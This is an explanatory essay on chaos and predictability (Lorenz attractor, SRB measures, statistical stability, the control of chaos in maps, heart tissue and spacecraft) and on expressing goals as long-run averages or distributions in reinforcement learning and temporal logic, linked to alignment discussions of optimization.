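A mathematical model is well posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the starting state. The Lorenz equations meet all three conditions even though they are chaotic. *The ground of optimization* explains the third condition as meaning that the system's behaviour is "not too chaotic", and suggests that it may be related to robustness. But continuity requires only that, for any chosen time and tolerance, some starting error is small enough to keep the later error within the tolerance. For the Lorenz equations over 100 time units, an error in the 39th digit is small enough. Continuity doesn't require a single starting error to be small enough for all future times, and for these equations none is.

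Well-posedness also does not make a system robust in Flint's sense. A frictionless pendulum is well posed, but it never returns to its old swing after a push.

An equation that does fail the test is

dx/dt = 3x^(2/3).

Under the equation dx/dt = 3x^(2/3), a system that starts at exactly 0 can stay there forever or follow x = t³. If x starts even slightly above 0, it exceeds 1 after one time unit, so reducing the initial error cannot delay this any longer. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere might have a similar fixed limit on how far ahead it can be predicted, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.

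Solutions of the equations of fluid motion can also break down for reasons unrelated to chaos. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI heavily, proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, at which point the smooth solution ceases to exist. Solutions of Lorenz's three equations, which drastically simplify fluid motion, cannot blow up.

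### What the rule guarantees

PlanetMath's *Lorenz Equations* describes an ellipsoid that every solution enters in finite time and never leaves. A similar bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let D be the distance from the point x = 0, y = 0, z = 38. The Lorenz equations give

½ × (rate of change of D²) = 963 − 10x² − y² − (8/3)(z − 19)².

The right-hand side is negative whenever D is more than 39.3, so every trajectory comes within 40 units of this point and stays there. One can predict this without measuring the starting state.

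The long-run frequencies are less obvious, but a simpler chaotic system shows how they can be predictable. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it at each step, and subtract 1 if the result is 1 or more. Errors double too, so an error of a millionth grows as large as the interval after about 20 steps. In binary notation, each step deletes the first digit after the point. The number is in the lower half of the interval when its first digit is 0 and in the upper half when it is 1, so someone who knows 20 digits can forecast only 20 steps. But in almost every number, half of the digits are 0, so the system spends half its time in each half of the interval. One exception is 1/7, which cycles through 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 and so spends two thirds of its time in the lower half, but a number picked at random has probability zero of being an exception.

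For a general system, mathematicians describe such frequencies with a Sinai-Ruelle-Bowen measure, or SRB measure, named after Yakov Sinai, David Ruelle and Rufus Bowen. This makes the idea of the natural measure precise. *Statistical stability of Geometric Lorenz attractors* (2012) defines a measure μ as an SRB measure if, for a set of starting states with positive volume, the average of any continuous quantity f over time equals its average over μ:

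(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ f(state at time t) dt → ∫ f dμ as T → ∞.

The condition of positive volume excludes special starting points, such as those on the unstable loops inside the Lorenz attractor. Each loop has its own frequencies, but together the loops take up no volume.

In the Lorenz model, the long-run average of z is about 23.5 from almost any starting point. The equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, and there is only one SRB measure, so the system spends half its time with x positive and half with x negative. The typical error in an average estimated from a run of length T shrinks as 1/√T, so ten times the accuracy requires a run a hundred times as long.

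### Tucker's proof

For decades nobody had proved that the Lorenz attractor existed. The simulations might have shown only a very long transient before the system settled into a stable cycle with a huge number of circuits. In the 1970s mathematicians avoided this problem by studying a "geometric" Lorenz model, an idealized flow that has the properties the simulations suggested. A cut across this flow can be divided into a family of lines. The return map brings states on the same line closer together and pushes different lines apart. A single number gives a state's position among the lines. This number follows a rule of its own, much like the doubling rule, and the frequencies of the whole flow can be worked out from that rule.

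Warwick Tucker proved in 1999 that the original equations have these properties. *Rapid mixing for the Lorenz attractor and statistical limit laws* (2013) notes that results about the geometric model, including its unique SRB measure, therefore apply to the Lorenz attractor. Tucker used a computer to follow small boxes of states from the cut until they returned to it, with strict bounds on every rounding error. Trajectories can linger for arbitrarily long near the resting state at x = y = z = 0, so he used formulas there instead. He had to follow each box for only one return, which is well within the forecast horizon. The squeezing and stretching recur at every return, so this short calculation also covers all later returns.

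Such proofs remain difficult for other systems. Benedicks and Young constructed SRB measures for some Hénon attractors. The Rössler system, a standard example of chaos, has three equations and only one product of two variables. *Existence of SRB measures for some Rössler systems* (2026) proves that if one of the system's constants is chosen at random close to a particular value, there is a positive chance that the system has a strange attractor with an SRB measure.

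### Following a cloud of starting states

Forecasters can also follow a cloud of possible starting states. On a limit cycle, a small cloud that starts at one phase keeps circling together, so its distribution never settles. On the Lorenz attractor, the cloud spreads out until its distribution matches the SRB measure, because the system is mixing. In a mixing system, the chance of finding the state in region A now and in region B much later approaches the share of time spent in A multiplied by the share spent in B. After a long time, knowing that the state was in A does not help predict whether it is in B.

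*Attracting measures* (2025) explains that mixing makes the cloud converge to the SRB measure on Axiom A attractors, where stretching and squeezing are uniform. According to *On the statistical stability of Lorenz attractors with a C¹⁺ᵅ stable foliation* (Bahsoun and Ruziboev, 2017), Araújo and Melbourne proved that the Lorenz system mixes exponentially fast.

A clock's phase is predictable far ahead because the clock keeps its phase over time, while the Lorenz system eventually loses all information about where on the attractor it started.

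### When the equations are slightly wrong

An error in the equations also ruins a forecast of the path. If the true heating strength is 28.001 and a modeller uses 28, the true and modelled trajectories diverge within about ten time units, even from identical starts. But the average of z differs by only about 0.001.

Bahsoun and Ruziboev proved this for any continuous quantity. As the change to the equations shrinks to zero, the quantity's long-run average approaches its original value, a property called statistical stability. The change must be small both in the rates at which the variables move and in how those rates vary from place to place. *Singular hyperbolic attractors are statistical stable* (Fanaee and Soufi, 2020) extended the result to a broader class of attractors.

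In some chaotic systems, a tiny change in a parameter can greatly change the long-run average. The logistic map multiplies a number x by r(1 − x) at each step. At r = 4 it is chaotic and the average of x is 0.5. At a particular value of r about 0.0000006 lower, almost every start leads to a stable cycle of 12 numbers, most of them close to 0, with an average of 0.14. The map's graph is flat at its peak, so states near the peak are squeezed together, and a cycle that passes through it can be stable. The return map of the Lorenz system has no flat spot, and its stretching prevents any stable cycle. *Statistical instability for contracting Lorenz flows* (2019) concerns variants of the Lorenz flow whose return map has a flat spot.

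### Weather and climate

A weather forecast predicts the path the atmosphere will take, while a climate forecast predicts how often different conditions will occur. Meteorologists generally put the limit of day-by-day forecasting at about two weeks. Forecasting centres run their models from many slightly different starting states to see how quickly the results spread apart, which shows whether the current weather is unusually hard to predict. Beyond about two weeks, the results vary about as much as the weather normally does in that season.

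*On convergence of linear response formulae in some piecewise hyperbolic maps* (2022) explains that the SRB measure of an atmospheric system encodes climatic probabilities. Linear response theory estimates how these probabilities change when the system changes slightly. In the Lorenz model, a weak constant push leaves the two spirals almost where they were but changes how much time the system spends on each. A push towards a warmer state could therefore in principle make a cold pattern more frequent. *Data-driven methods for computation of optimal linear response in high-dimensional dynamical systems* (2026) uses the theory in reverse to calculate which small change to the Lorenz equations would most increase the system's tendency to stay in one of two regions.

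This reasoning assumes that the rule is constant. If greenhouse gases keep rising, the frequencies change while one is trying to measure them.

### Scoring a forecast after its horizon

Neural networks trained to forecast chaotic systems face the same limit. If a quantity varies around its mean with variance σ², a forecast that repeats the mean beyond the prediction horizon has an expected squared error of σ². A forecast with the same statistics as the real system, but uncorrelated with it, has an error of 2σ². Training a network only to minimise squared error therefore favours predicting the mean at that range over reproducing the system's motion.

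*Context parroting* (2025) gave several pretrained models a short stretch of the Lorenz system's x and found that most soon underestimated the swings, often converging to the mean. The model Chronos did well by copying from its input. *Panda* (2025) introduces a model of the same name, pretrained on chaotic systems, and compares it with Chronos on a system that was not in their training data. Chronos settled into a repeating cycle and Panda drifted to the mean, so both replaced a strange attractor with a simpler one.

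Researchers therefore also compare how often the forecast and the real system visit different states over the long run. *PhyxMamba* (2025) notes that a low prediction error does not guarantee that the two agree. On El Niño data, the mismatch between the forecast and real distributions of states was 0.451 for its own model and 4.371 for the best pretrained model used without retraining. Researchers can also build the comparison into training. *ChaosNexus* (2025) penalises differences between the two distributions, and without this penalty its forecasts drift off the attractor.

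*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025) presents DynaMix, which reproduces the long-run statistics of unfamiliar systems from a sample of their behaviour, without retraining. Its training data came mainly from artificial chaotic systems with three variables. It still has trouble when a system's statistics change over time.

Correct frequencies do not guarantee that a model can generate the motion stably. A recording of the Lorenz system played backwards has the same frequencies as the original, but its Lyapunov exponents have the opposite signs. Nearby states separate at a rate of 14.57 per time unit, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 in less than one time unit, and volumes in state space grow instead of shrinking. *An Arrow of Time in Stable Autonomous Generation* (2026) proves that a broad class of models cannot reproduce the reversed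 motion exactly as an attractor.

### The chess master's win

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* gives two similar examples of predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A bad chess player can predict that Garry Kasparov will beat a weaker grandmaster, but not which moves Kasparov will make. A passenger in an unfamiliar city can predict that a friend driving to the airport will arrive there, without knowing which turns the friend will take or even where the drive begins. Yudkowsky regards this as characteristic of optimization processes, including intelligence.

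The Lorenz attractor fits part of the description, since one can predict that the system will reach it from almost any starting point. In chess, though, the uncertainty ends with the game, because once Kasparov has won, anyone can see the final position on the board. A Lorenz system never reaches a final position, so a forecaster who observes its state once has to observe it again later to know where it is.

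In the earlier comparison of targets, a measurement to one part in 1,024 contained 30 bits. Of these, 20.6 locate the system on the attractor, and they soon lose their value for forecasting. The other 9.4 come from knowing that the system is on the attractor at all, which remains true.

The reasons we can be certain of the destination differ too. Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path to a predictable hole. One reply was that probabilities for each bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up, but a weak player's probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves would not predict his win unless the player also knew that Kasparov was trying to win. The Lorenz model is like the pinball in this respect, because its equations are enough to work out where it ends up. Another commenter pointed out that we can predict the temperature of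 a room with a thermostat without predicting when the heating will come on, and that all control systems work this way. Being able to predict a system's destination but not its path is therefore weak evidence that the system is intelligent.

### Mixing inside the target

Mixing can also seem to rule out optimization. In *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, a survey of mathematical tools for the theory of agents, Altair says that nothing can optimize the state of a system whose dynamics inevitably scramble all its states together.

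The argument is sound when the mixing covers the whole state space and preserves volume. The chance that the system is in a given region then approaches that region's share of the volume. The system will be in a target that takes up 1% of the space 1% of the time, wherever it started. The only target it reliably reaches and stays in is the whole space, which does not meet Flint's requirement that a target be smaller than its basin.

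The Lorenz system mixes only on its attractor, a set with zero volume that it approaches from a large region of starting states. Mixing does rule out smaller targets inside the attractor. For example, the system spends half its time on each side, so the left side cannot be its target, however long it runs.

### What chaos leaves to know

Systems without friction have no attractor to make them predictable, but they have conserved quantities. When frictionless billiard balls collide without losing energy, a small error in a ball's direction grows by a factor of roughly L/(2R) at each collision, where L is the distance the ball travelled beforehand and R is the radius of the balls. For balls 5.7 cm wide and 57 cm apart, the factor is 10, so an error of a millionth of a radian becomes large after about six collisions. The total energy remains predictable because collisions do not amplify an error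 in it.

A gas behaves similarly, with molecules in place of balls. Its energy, volume and number of molecules determine its temperature and pressure, and other details of its starting state soon stop being useful. Some AI alignment researchers infer that chaos explains why a few summary quantities suit so many purposes. They also infer that even a superintelligence would describe a gas with these quantities, because its measurements would also have limited precision. The argument is less convincing for concepts outside physics. For example, historians find the concept of accuracy useful even though the accuracy of an old document may have no predictable effect on anything.

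Dissipation also erases the effect of the starting energy. Two Lorenz systems that start with very different energies end up with the same averages. If a system has several attractors, the starting state still determines which one it reaches, but the frequencies on that attractor depend only on the rule.

### A measure that comes out negative

Another proposal from AI alignment research measures optimization by sensitivity. One changes a quantity slightly and records how far some later quantity moves, first while another part of the system responds and then with that part held to its original course. The score is

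−ln(movement with the response / movement without it),

so it is positive if the response reduces the movement. Suppose a heater adjusts its output in proportion to the error in a room's temperature, and ignore heat lost through the walls. If the room starts one degree warmer and the heater keeps to its original schedule, the room stays one degree warmer. If the heater responds, the difference shrinks as e^(−kt), where k is the strength of the response, and the score is kt.

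When the Lorenz system is chaotic, the scores fluctuate wildly and usually tend to become negative. Under the equation for x, a gap in x shrinks at a rate of 10 if y and z follow their original trajectories. If y and z change in response to the gap, it grows at an average rate of 0.906, so the score falls by about 10.9 per time unit.

But the scores are also negative without chaos, when the heating is so weak that the system comes to rest from every start. With the heating parameter at 0.5 instead of 28, a gap in x fades at a rate of about 0.48 if y and z respond to it, much slower than the rate of 10 without their response. The scores measure whether some variables steady the others, and in the Lorenz system they don't. Flint's definition concerns the system as a whole, which can converge even if its parts make one another's deviations last longer.

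## Does sensitive dependence make a chaotic system easier to steer?

Sensitive dependence makes long forecasts unreliable because a tiny error in the state soon has large effects. Tiny deliberate changes also have large effects, so well-timed ones can hold a chaotic system on a regular cycle. They can only hold it on cycles that it could already follow.

### Cycles inside the attractor

A typical strange attractor contains infinitely many closed loops. A system that starts exactly on one of them repeats it forever, but the loops are unstable, so any small deviation grows and carries the system away from the loop.

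The doubling rule for numbers between 0 and 1 shows why there are so many unstable cycles. A number follows a cycle whenever its binary digits repeat. Repeating 01 gives the cycle between 1/3 and 2/3, and infinitely many other patterns give different cycles. The lecture notes in Caltech's *Controlling Chaos* prove that Axiom A attractors contain unstable cycles of any period. For most other attractors the evidence comes from computation, as with the loops Viswanath computed in the Lorenz attractor.

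A chaotic trajectory eventually visits every part of its attractor, so it repeatedly passes close to each of these loops. In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) proposed waiting until the system comes near a useful loop, then keeping it there with small, well-timed changes to one adjustable parameter.

### Holding the logistic map at a point

The logistic map, which takes x to rx(1 − x), is chaotic at r = 3.9. It has a fixed point at x = 1 − 1/r = 0.744, where the slope of its graph is 2 − r = −1.9. A small deviation d from the fixed point becomes about −1.9d at the next step, so it switches sides and nearly doubles. A deviation of 0.01 exceeds 0.1 after four steps.

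Raising r by Δr raises the next x by x(1 − x)Δr, which is 0.191Δr near the fixed point. To cancel the deviation, one needs

Δr = (1.9/0.191) d ≈ 10d.

If r may change by at most 0.1, or 2.6%, the correction can work once x is within 0.01 of the fixed point. If x is 0.01 too high, the rule raises r to 4.0, and the next x is only 0.0009 too low, an error that remains because the graph is curved. One step later the error is about 0.000007. The corrections shrink along with the error, so r goes back to 3.9 and x stays at the fixed point, which is still unstable.

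If x visited all parts of the interval from 0 to 1 equally often, it would land within 0.01 of the fixed point about once in 50 steps. It actually visits some parts more often than others, but the wait is still tens of steps. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) shows that for maps of a single variable, halving the permitted change in r doubles the average wait.

The target is easy to change. At r = 3.9 the map also has an unstable cycle that alternates between 0.359 and 0.897. To hold x on this cycle, one changes 0.744 to 0.359 and the factor 10 to −4.8 in the rule, and makes a correction every second step. Without the old corrections, x leaves the fixed point and wanders until it comes close enough to 0.359 for the new rule to take effect.

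Chaos helps because of this wandering. At r = 3.2 the map is not chaotic and settles into a stable cycle between 0.513 and 0.799. It also has an unstable fixed point at 0.6875, and the same kind of rule could hold x there. But x never comes near that point by itself, and moving it there in a single step takes a 14% change in r. A lasting change of 3% would shift the stable cycle by at most about 0.04. Ott and his co-authors concluded more generally that one can choose the best of many cycles in a chaotic system but is stuck with roughly the existing cycle in a periodic one.

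### Systems with more variables

In a system such as the Lorenz model, one applies the method to the return map on a cut across the loop. The loop appears there as a fixed point that usually attracts states along one direction and repels them along another. Changing the parameter slightly moves this fixed point. The controller chooses the change so that the next crossing falls on the attracting direction, and the system then approaches the loop without further help. The required change is

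Δp = (λ/(λ − 1)) × d/g,

where d is the deviation along the repelling direction, λ is the factor by which it grows per crossing, and g is how far the fixed point moves along that direction per unit of p. For the logistic map, λ is −1.9 and g is 1/r² = 0.066, which gives 10d again. Experimenters can estimate all of these quantities from recordings, so they do not need the system's equations.

Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map in simulation. The average wait followed the power law they had derived, which implies that making the permitted change ten times smaller makes the wait about 15 times longer. When they added noise, x stayed near the fixed point most of the time, but an occasional large kick pushed it away. It then moved chaotically until it came close enough for the controller to control it again.

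### Aiming instead of waiting

Sensitive dependence can also shorten the time needed to reach a chosen point. The Hénon map's largest Lyapunov exponent is 0.419 per step, so the effect of a nudge of one part in 10,000 grows to the width of the attractor in about ln(10,000)/0.419 ≈ 22 steps. By then, different nudges of this size can lead to almost any part of the attractor. Without a nudge, the map would take around 100,000 steps to come within one part in 10,000 of a typical chosen point, because the attractor's dimension is 1.26 and 10,000^1.26 is about 110,000.

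Richter (2017), in *Scale–invariance of ruggedness measures in fractal fitness landscapes*, studied this technique, called targeting, by changing the parameters of several chaotic maps once, at the start. Targeting the Hénon map's fixed point became possible only after about 20 steps. Beyond that, the distance by which the system misses the target is a fractal function of the parameter change. Better and worse choices are interleaved at ever smaller scales, so a good one is hard to find. Targeting also needs precise measurements, because landing within 1% after errors have grown 10,000-fold requires knowing the starting state to one part in a million, unless the aim is corrected on the way.

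*Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experimental test, in which small changes quickly brought a chaotic system to a chosen state.

### A ribbon, a rabbit's heart and a spacecraft

Physicists first tried the holding method in 1990 on a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip whose stiffness depends on the magnetic field around it. The ribbon vibrated chaotically. The experimenters had no model of the ribbon, but by making small changes to one parameter they held it on an unstable cycle that closed after one return to the cut or on one that closed after two, and they could switch between them. Other groups controlled electronic circuits, lasers, a loop of convecting fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

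Garfinkel and colleagues (1992), in *Controlling Cardiac Chaos*, used the drug ouabain, usually with adrenaline, to make tissue from the wall between the lower chambers of rabbit hearts beat spontaneously. The tissue beat regularly at first, then in repeating patterns of two or more beats, and in about 85% of cases the beating became irregular. The researchers plotted each interval between beats against the previous one. The points formed an extended shape that did not fill the plane, which they took as a sign of chaos.

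The team could not change any parameter of the tissue fast enough to control it in the usual way, so they moved the system's state instead. A computer monitored the beats for 5 to 60 seconds to locate the unstable fixed point, where all intervals between beats are equal. When the rhythm came near this point, the computer triggered the next beat early with an electrical pulse. The pulse could shorten an interval but not lengthen it.

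The method worked in 8 of 11 runs. Because the corrections were imprecise, it never produced a steady beat, only patterns that repeated every few beats, typically three. The computer needed at most one pulse per three beats on average. In one preparation, regular pacing at nearly the same average rate as the control pulses had no effect, so the timing mattered. The irregular beating returned when the computer stopped. Garfinkel's team cautioned that they had not established whether the results applied to human arrhythmias, since only a lethal dose of such a drug would be likely to produce so irregular a rhythm in a person.

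Space navigators exploited sensitive dependence before 1990. The ISEE-3 spacecraft spent four years observing the solar wind from an orbit around L1, a point between the Earth and the Sun where a spacecraft can keep pace with the Earth. Such an orbit is unstable, with small deviations doubling about every 16 days. In June 1982 controllers began to steer the craft away. According to HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner*, it took 37 engine burns, five lunar flybys and two close passes of the Earth over 18 months to send it towards the comet, which it met some 70 million km from the Earth.

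The Worlds of David Darling's *International Cometary Explorer* describes the craft as the first steered by chaotic control. Drew Ex Machina's *ICE The First Comet Flyby* reports that 75% of its original 91 kg of fuel remained, so a shortage was not the reason for the route, although Darling's article says very little was left. The Moon's gravity also did much of the steering. The mission is an example of targeting, not of holding a system on a loop. Motion under gravity alone has no attractor, so a craft that misses its target may never return for a second try.

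### What became of the method

The 1990 paper started a large field. Fradkov and Evans (2002), in *Control of Chaos*, found more than 2,700 papers by 2000 but very few rigorous results, since most papers relied on simulation. Researchers often reported slow convergence because they used only small changes. Fradkov and Evans also point out that it is difficult to learn a system's behaviour while controlling it, because good control removes the variation needed for learning.

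A popular alternative by the physicist Kęstutis Pyragas applies a force proportional to the difference between the system's present state and its state one period earlier. The force vanishes once the system follows a cycle of that period. The method therefore requires knowing only the period, but it is hard to prove when it will work.

Control can also fail after working for a long time. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* uses the logistic map's rule at r = 3.9 to control a larger system. In its 2017 simulation, the motion was regular from about time 124 to about 477, then became chaotic again.

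Researchers hoped to calm a fibrillating heart with a few small pulses, but this has not worked out. Different parts of the heart are in different states during fibrillation, and *Control of Spatio-temporal Chaos in the Heart* (Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization) explains that controlling this kind of chaos takes many control sites, which are hard to create in living tissue. *Chaos control in cardiac dynamics* (Suth, Luther and Lilienkamp, 2024) describes a high-energy shock as the treatment still in use and tests its proposed replacement, well-timed weak pulses, only in simulation. *Optimising low-energy defibrillation in 2D cardiac tissue with a genetic algorithm* reports that experiments in living animals have cut the energy per pulse by 80–90%. These newer methods end the chaotic activity instead of steering the heart onto a cycle within it.

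The 1990 type of feedback has worked better on simpler rhythms. *Advances in Cardiac Pacing* describes a study of five patients in whom pacing had made the conduction time between the upper and lower chambers of the heart alternate from beat to beat. Feedback restored steady conduction in 52 of 54 attempts. The alternation was periodic, not chaotic, so the study shows that feedback can stabilize an unstable rhythm but not that chaos makes this easier.

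### Robust and retargetable

Under the doubling rule, noise and feedback of the same size have different effects. Suppose each step also shifts x by up to 0.02 in either direction, with x wrapping around from 1 to 0. If the shifts are random, x still spends equal time in every part of the interval, because a random shift leaves an evenly spread number evenly spread. If a controller instead chooses the shifts to cancel each deviation from the cycle between 1/3 and 2/3, it can hold x on that cycle once x comes within 0.01 of either point, which takes about 25 steps on average.

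Unlike the controller, random disturbances are very unlikely to keep x near the cycle for long. While x is within 0.01 of the cycle, a random shift has at most an even chance of keeping it there for another step, so the chance that 100 in a row would do so is less than one in 10³⁰.

The Lorenz model behaves similarly, and it also draws in states from outside its attractor. A lasting 3% increase in its heating strength raises the long-run average of z only from 23.5 to about 24.3, and the effects of random changes that average zero largely cancel out. Some chaotic systems are less robust. In the logistic map, for example, a tiny change in r can replace chaos with a stable cycle.

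In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar suspect a trade-off between robustness and retargetability. They reason that if a small change can give a system a new target, a disturbance might make the same change by accident, and the new target may not overlap with the old one. For example, a computer that one can retarget by changing its input is not robust to surroundings that change its input. This argument largely doesn't apply to the Lorenz model, because a disturbance has to track the system's state to retarget it, which random noise almost never does. The new target also lies inside the old one, since the controlled system follows a loop that is part of the attractor.

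The controller cannot send the system outside the attractor. Changing a few numbers can retarget the system together with its controller, but not the system alone, much as in Flint's example of the robot and the vase. A rival controller in the surroundings could also take over the system with equally small changes. The system is therefore robust to disturbances that are unrelated to its state, but not to an adversary that can measure the state.

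Ott and colleagues suggested that engineers might deliberately build chaos into machines that must serve several purposes. They also speculated that the brain may need chaos to regulate the body flexibly. The experiments on heart tissue do not test that idea, because a drug caused the chaos and a computer provided the flexible control.

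## Can a goal be a long-run average or distribution instead of a state?

A goal can be a long-run average or a distribution, and engineers already build controllers for such goals. For example, a controller may aim for the lowest average heating cost, or for a robot to spend a third of its time in each of three rooms. No single state fulfils either goal. These goals suit systems that never stop, but they ignore order and timing, so a system can meet them in ways nobody wants.

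### Four kinds of goal

A calculator should give an answer and stop, whereas an operating system should keep responding. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, classified what one can require of programs that keep running. A good thing may have to happen always, at least once, infinitely many times, or continuously from some point on. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, expresses all of these with two symbols. F means "now or at some later time", and G means "now and at every later time". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) sets out the formulas:

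| Goal | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reach *a* at least once | F *a* | a parcel arrives |
| Stay in *a* forever | G *a* | a boiler never overheats |
| Return to *a* again and again | G F *a* | a bus keeps coming back to its depot |
| Reach *a* and then stay there | F G *a* | a ball settles on a valley floor |

In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, a system that satisfies F *a* achieves *a*, and one that satisfies F G *a* fixes it.

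A system on a limit cycle satisfies G F *a* for every state on the cycle, because it returns to each state once per period. A system that starts away from the cycle approaches it without quite reaching it, so *a* then has to mean "within a small distance of this state". With that change, a system that converges to a limit cycle satisfies F G for the whole loop and G F for each part of it. The Lorenz model satisfies the same formulas for its attractor, so they do not distinguish periodic motion from chaos.

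G F also doesn't limit the time between visits. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, A and B. An agent earns one point for each step it stays in B, but it must also keep returning to A. If it stays in B for k steps before each visit to A, it earns k points every k + 2 steps, which is 80% of the maximum for k = 8 and 98% for k = 98. If it makes each stay longer than the last, its average approaches the maximum and the share of time it spends in A approaches zero, even though it keeps returning to A forever.

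The fourth kind of goal sets requirements on these shares directly. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023), a tool for designing controllers, accepts requirements such as spending at least 60% of the time in green states.

### Averages and shares of time

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. A policy is its rule for choosing actions. The average-reward criterion ranks policies by

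J = lim (1/T) × (expected total reward over T steps) as T → ∞.

If a system's average never settles, the usual convention is to use the lowest value it keeps returning to. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) recommends the long-run average as a criterion for systems with no set end, such as queues, inventories and power grids.

The occupancy measure d gives the share of time that the system spends in each state in the long run. For a system on an attractor, the natural measure plays this role. If r(s) is the reward for a step in state s, then

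J = Σ r(s) d(s).

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that the same formula holds when rewards also depend on the action, with d defined over state-action pairs.

If the system keeps returning to some state, one can also compute J from a single cycle. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the rule that J is the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected cycle length. In the house with the on-off thermostat, the 10-kilowatt heater runs for 40 minutes of every 80 when it is 5 °C outside, so it uses 5 kilowatts on average. At −5 °C it runs for 120 minutes of every 144 and uses 8.3 kilowatts on average.

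A long-run average does not depend on anything that happens only at the beginning. Many learning programs instead use discounting, which multiplies each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight. Discounting can favour the wrong policy even when the goal is to reach a state once. Suppose a safe route always succeeds but takes 1,000 steps, and a risky one takes a single step but succeeds 10% of the time. At a factor of 0.99, success after 1,000 steps is worth about 0.00004 times as much as immediate success, so discounting favours the risky route. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no choice of discounted rewards avoids this problem in every environment, and that average rewards can express both reaching a state and staying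 in a safe set.

An occupancy measure gives only the long-run share of time a system spends in each state. A push that delays a clock doesn't change those shares, so a goal defined by occupancy cannot require the clock to show the right time.

### What a fixed reward cannot express

The formula for J is linear in d, so the score of a mixture of two occupancy measures is the same mixture of their scores. Many natural goals are not linear in d. For example, entropy measures how evenly a system covers its states. Its formula, −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s), is the same one that gave the information needed to locate a state on an attractor. A robot that always stays in room A, or always in room B, has an entropy of 0 bits. One that divides its time equally between them has an entropy of 1 bit, although a linear measure would give it 0. Matching a chosen distribution q is also a nonlinear goal. The usual measure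 of mismatch is Σ d(s) log₂(d(s)/q(s)), which is zero only when d equals q.

Suppose the robot should spend 70% of its time in room A and 30% in room B, and can stay or change rooms at each step. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same room, will in the long run spend all its time in A, all in B, or half in each. A policy that chooses at random can achieve the 70/30 split, for example by always leaving B and leaving A with probability 3/7. But Zahavy and colleagues point out that for any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is among the best. So any reward that makes the 70/30 split optimal makes at least one other split equally good.

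*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the possible occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. A linear score always reaches its maximum at a corner, so it cannot make an interior point the only optimum.

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by changing the reward repeatedly. In each round, its algorithm measures the current distribution, gives higher rewards to states that the agent visits too rarely, finds a good policy for those rewards and adds it to a mixture. The number of rounds needed does not depend on the number of states. An agent that follows the mixture picks one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. In the example with two rooms, a mixture could send 70% of robots to A forever and 30% to B forever, which would give the fleet as a whole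 the right distribution even though no robot would divide its time.

Zahavy and colleagues generalize this approach into a game in which one player chooses policies and the other keeps revising the rewards. The game covers exploration, imitation of an expert's occupancy measure, and limits on how often an agent may do something. With the standard methods, the error after K rounds shrinks as 1/√K, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

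Fixed rewards also fail for some goals about behaviour rather than distributions. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no reward works. If two policies are optimal, so is any policy that follows one in some states and the other in the rest, so an agent that zigzags between left and up would also be optimal. For the same reason, no reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

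Abel and colleagues also sampled random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. Their results assume discounting, deterministic policies, and a reward that depends only on the present step. Relaxing the last assumption often helps. If the grid's state included the previous move, a reward for repeating it would express the task.

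### Paying for recurrence

An agent that gets one point whenever *b* holds and maximizes its expected average per step can fail to maximize its chance of satisfying G F *b*. Suppose it must choose between two options. The first has a 90% chance of leading to a place where *b* always holds, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The second always leads to a place where *b* holds once every 100 steps. The expected averages are 0.9 and 0.01, so the agent prefers the first, although only the second is sure to satisfy G F *b*. Alur and colleagues proved that every reward scheme based only on whether *b* holds, even one with a finite memory, fails in this way in some environment.

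*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that a scheme with finite memory can work if it also has access to the environment's states and the agent's actions. It gives one point per step once the agent commits to a fixed routine that keeps passing through *b*, however rarely. In the example, the second option then gets an average of 1 and wins. Some other goals require memory. Without it, a car that never stops at a petrol station has the same long-run average as one that stops once, so a scheme for the goal of visiting the station exactly once has to count the visits.

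Kazemi and colleagues can use a simpler scheme because they assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Rewarding visits to *b* is then enough, since any memoryless policy with the highest average reward keeps returning to *b* if that is possible. Their program learns in one continuous run, without resetting the environment. It can also maximize another average among the policies that satisfy the recurrence goal, as in the example with states A and B. The best policy there needs unlimited memory to keep track of its lengthening stays, but a policy with a fixed k can get arbitrarily close to the same average.

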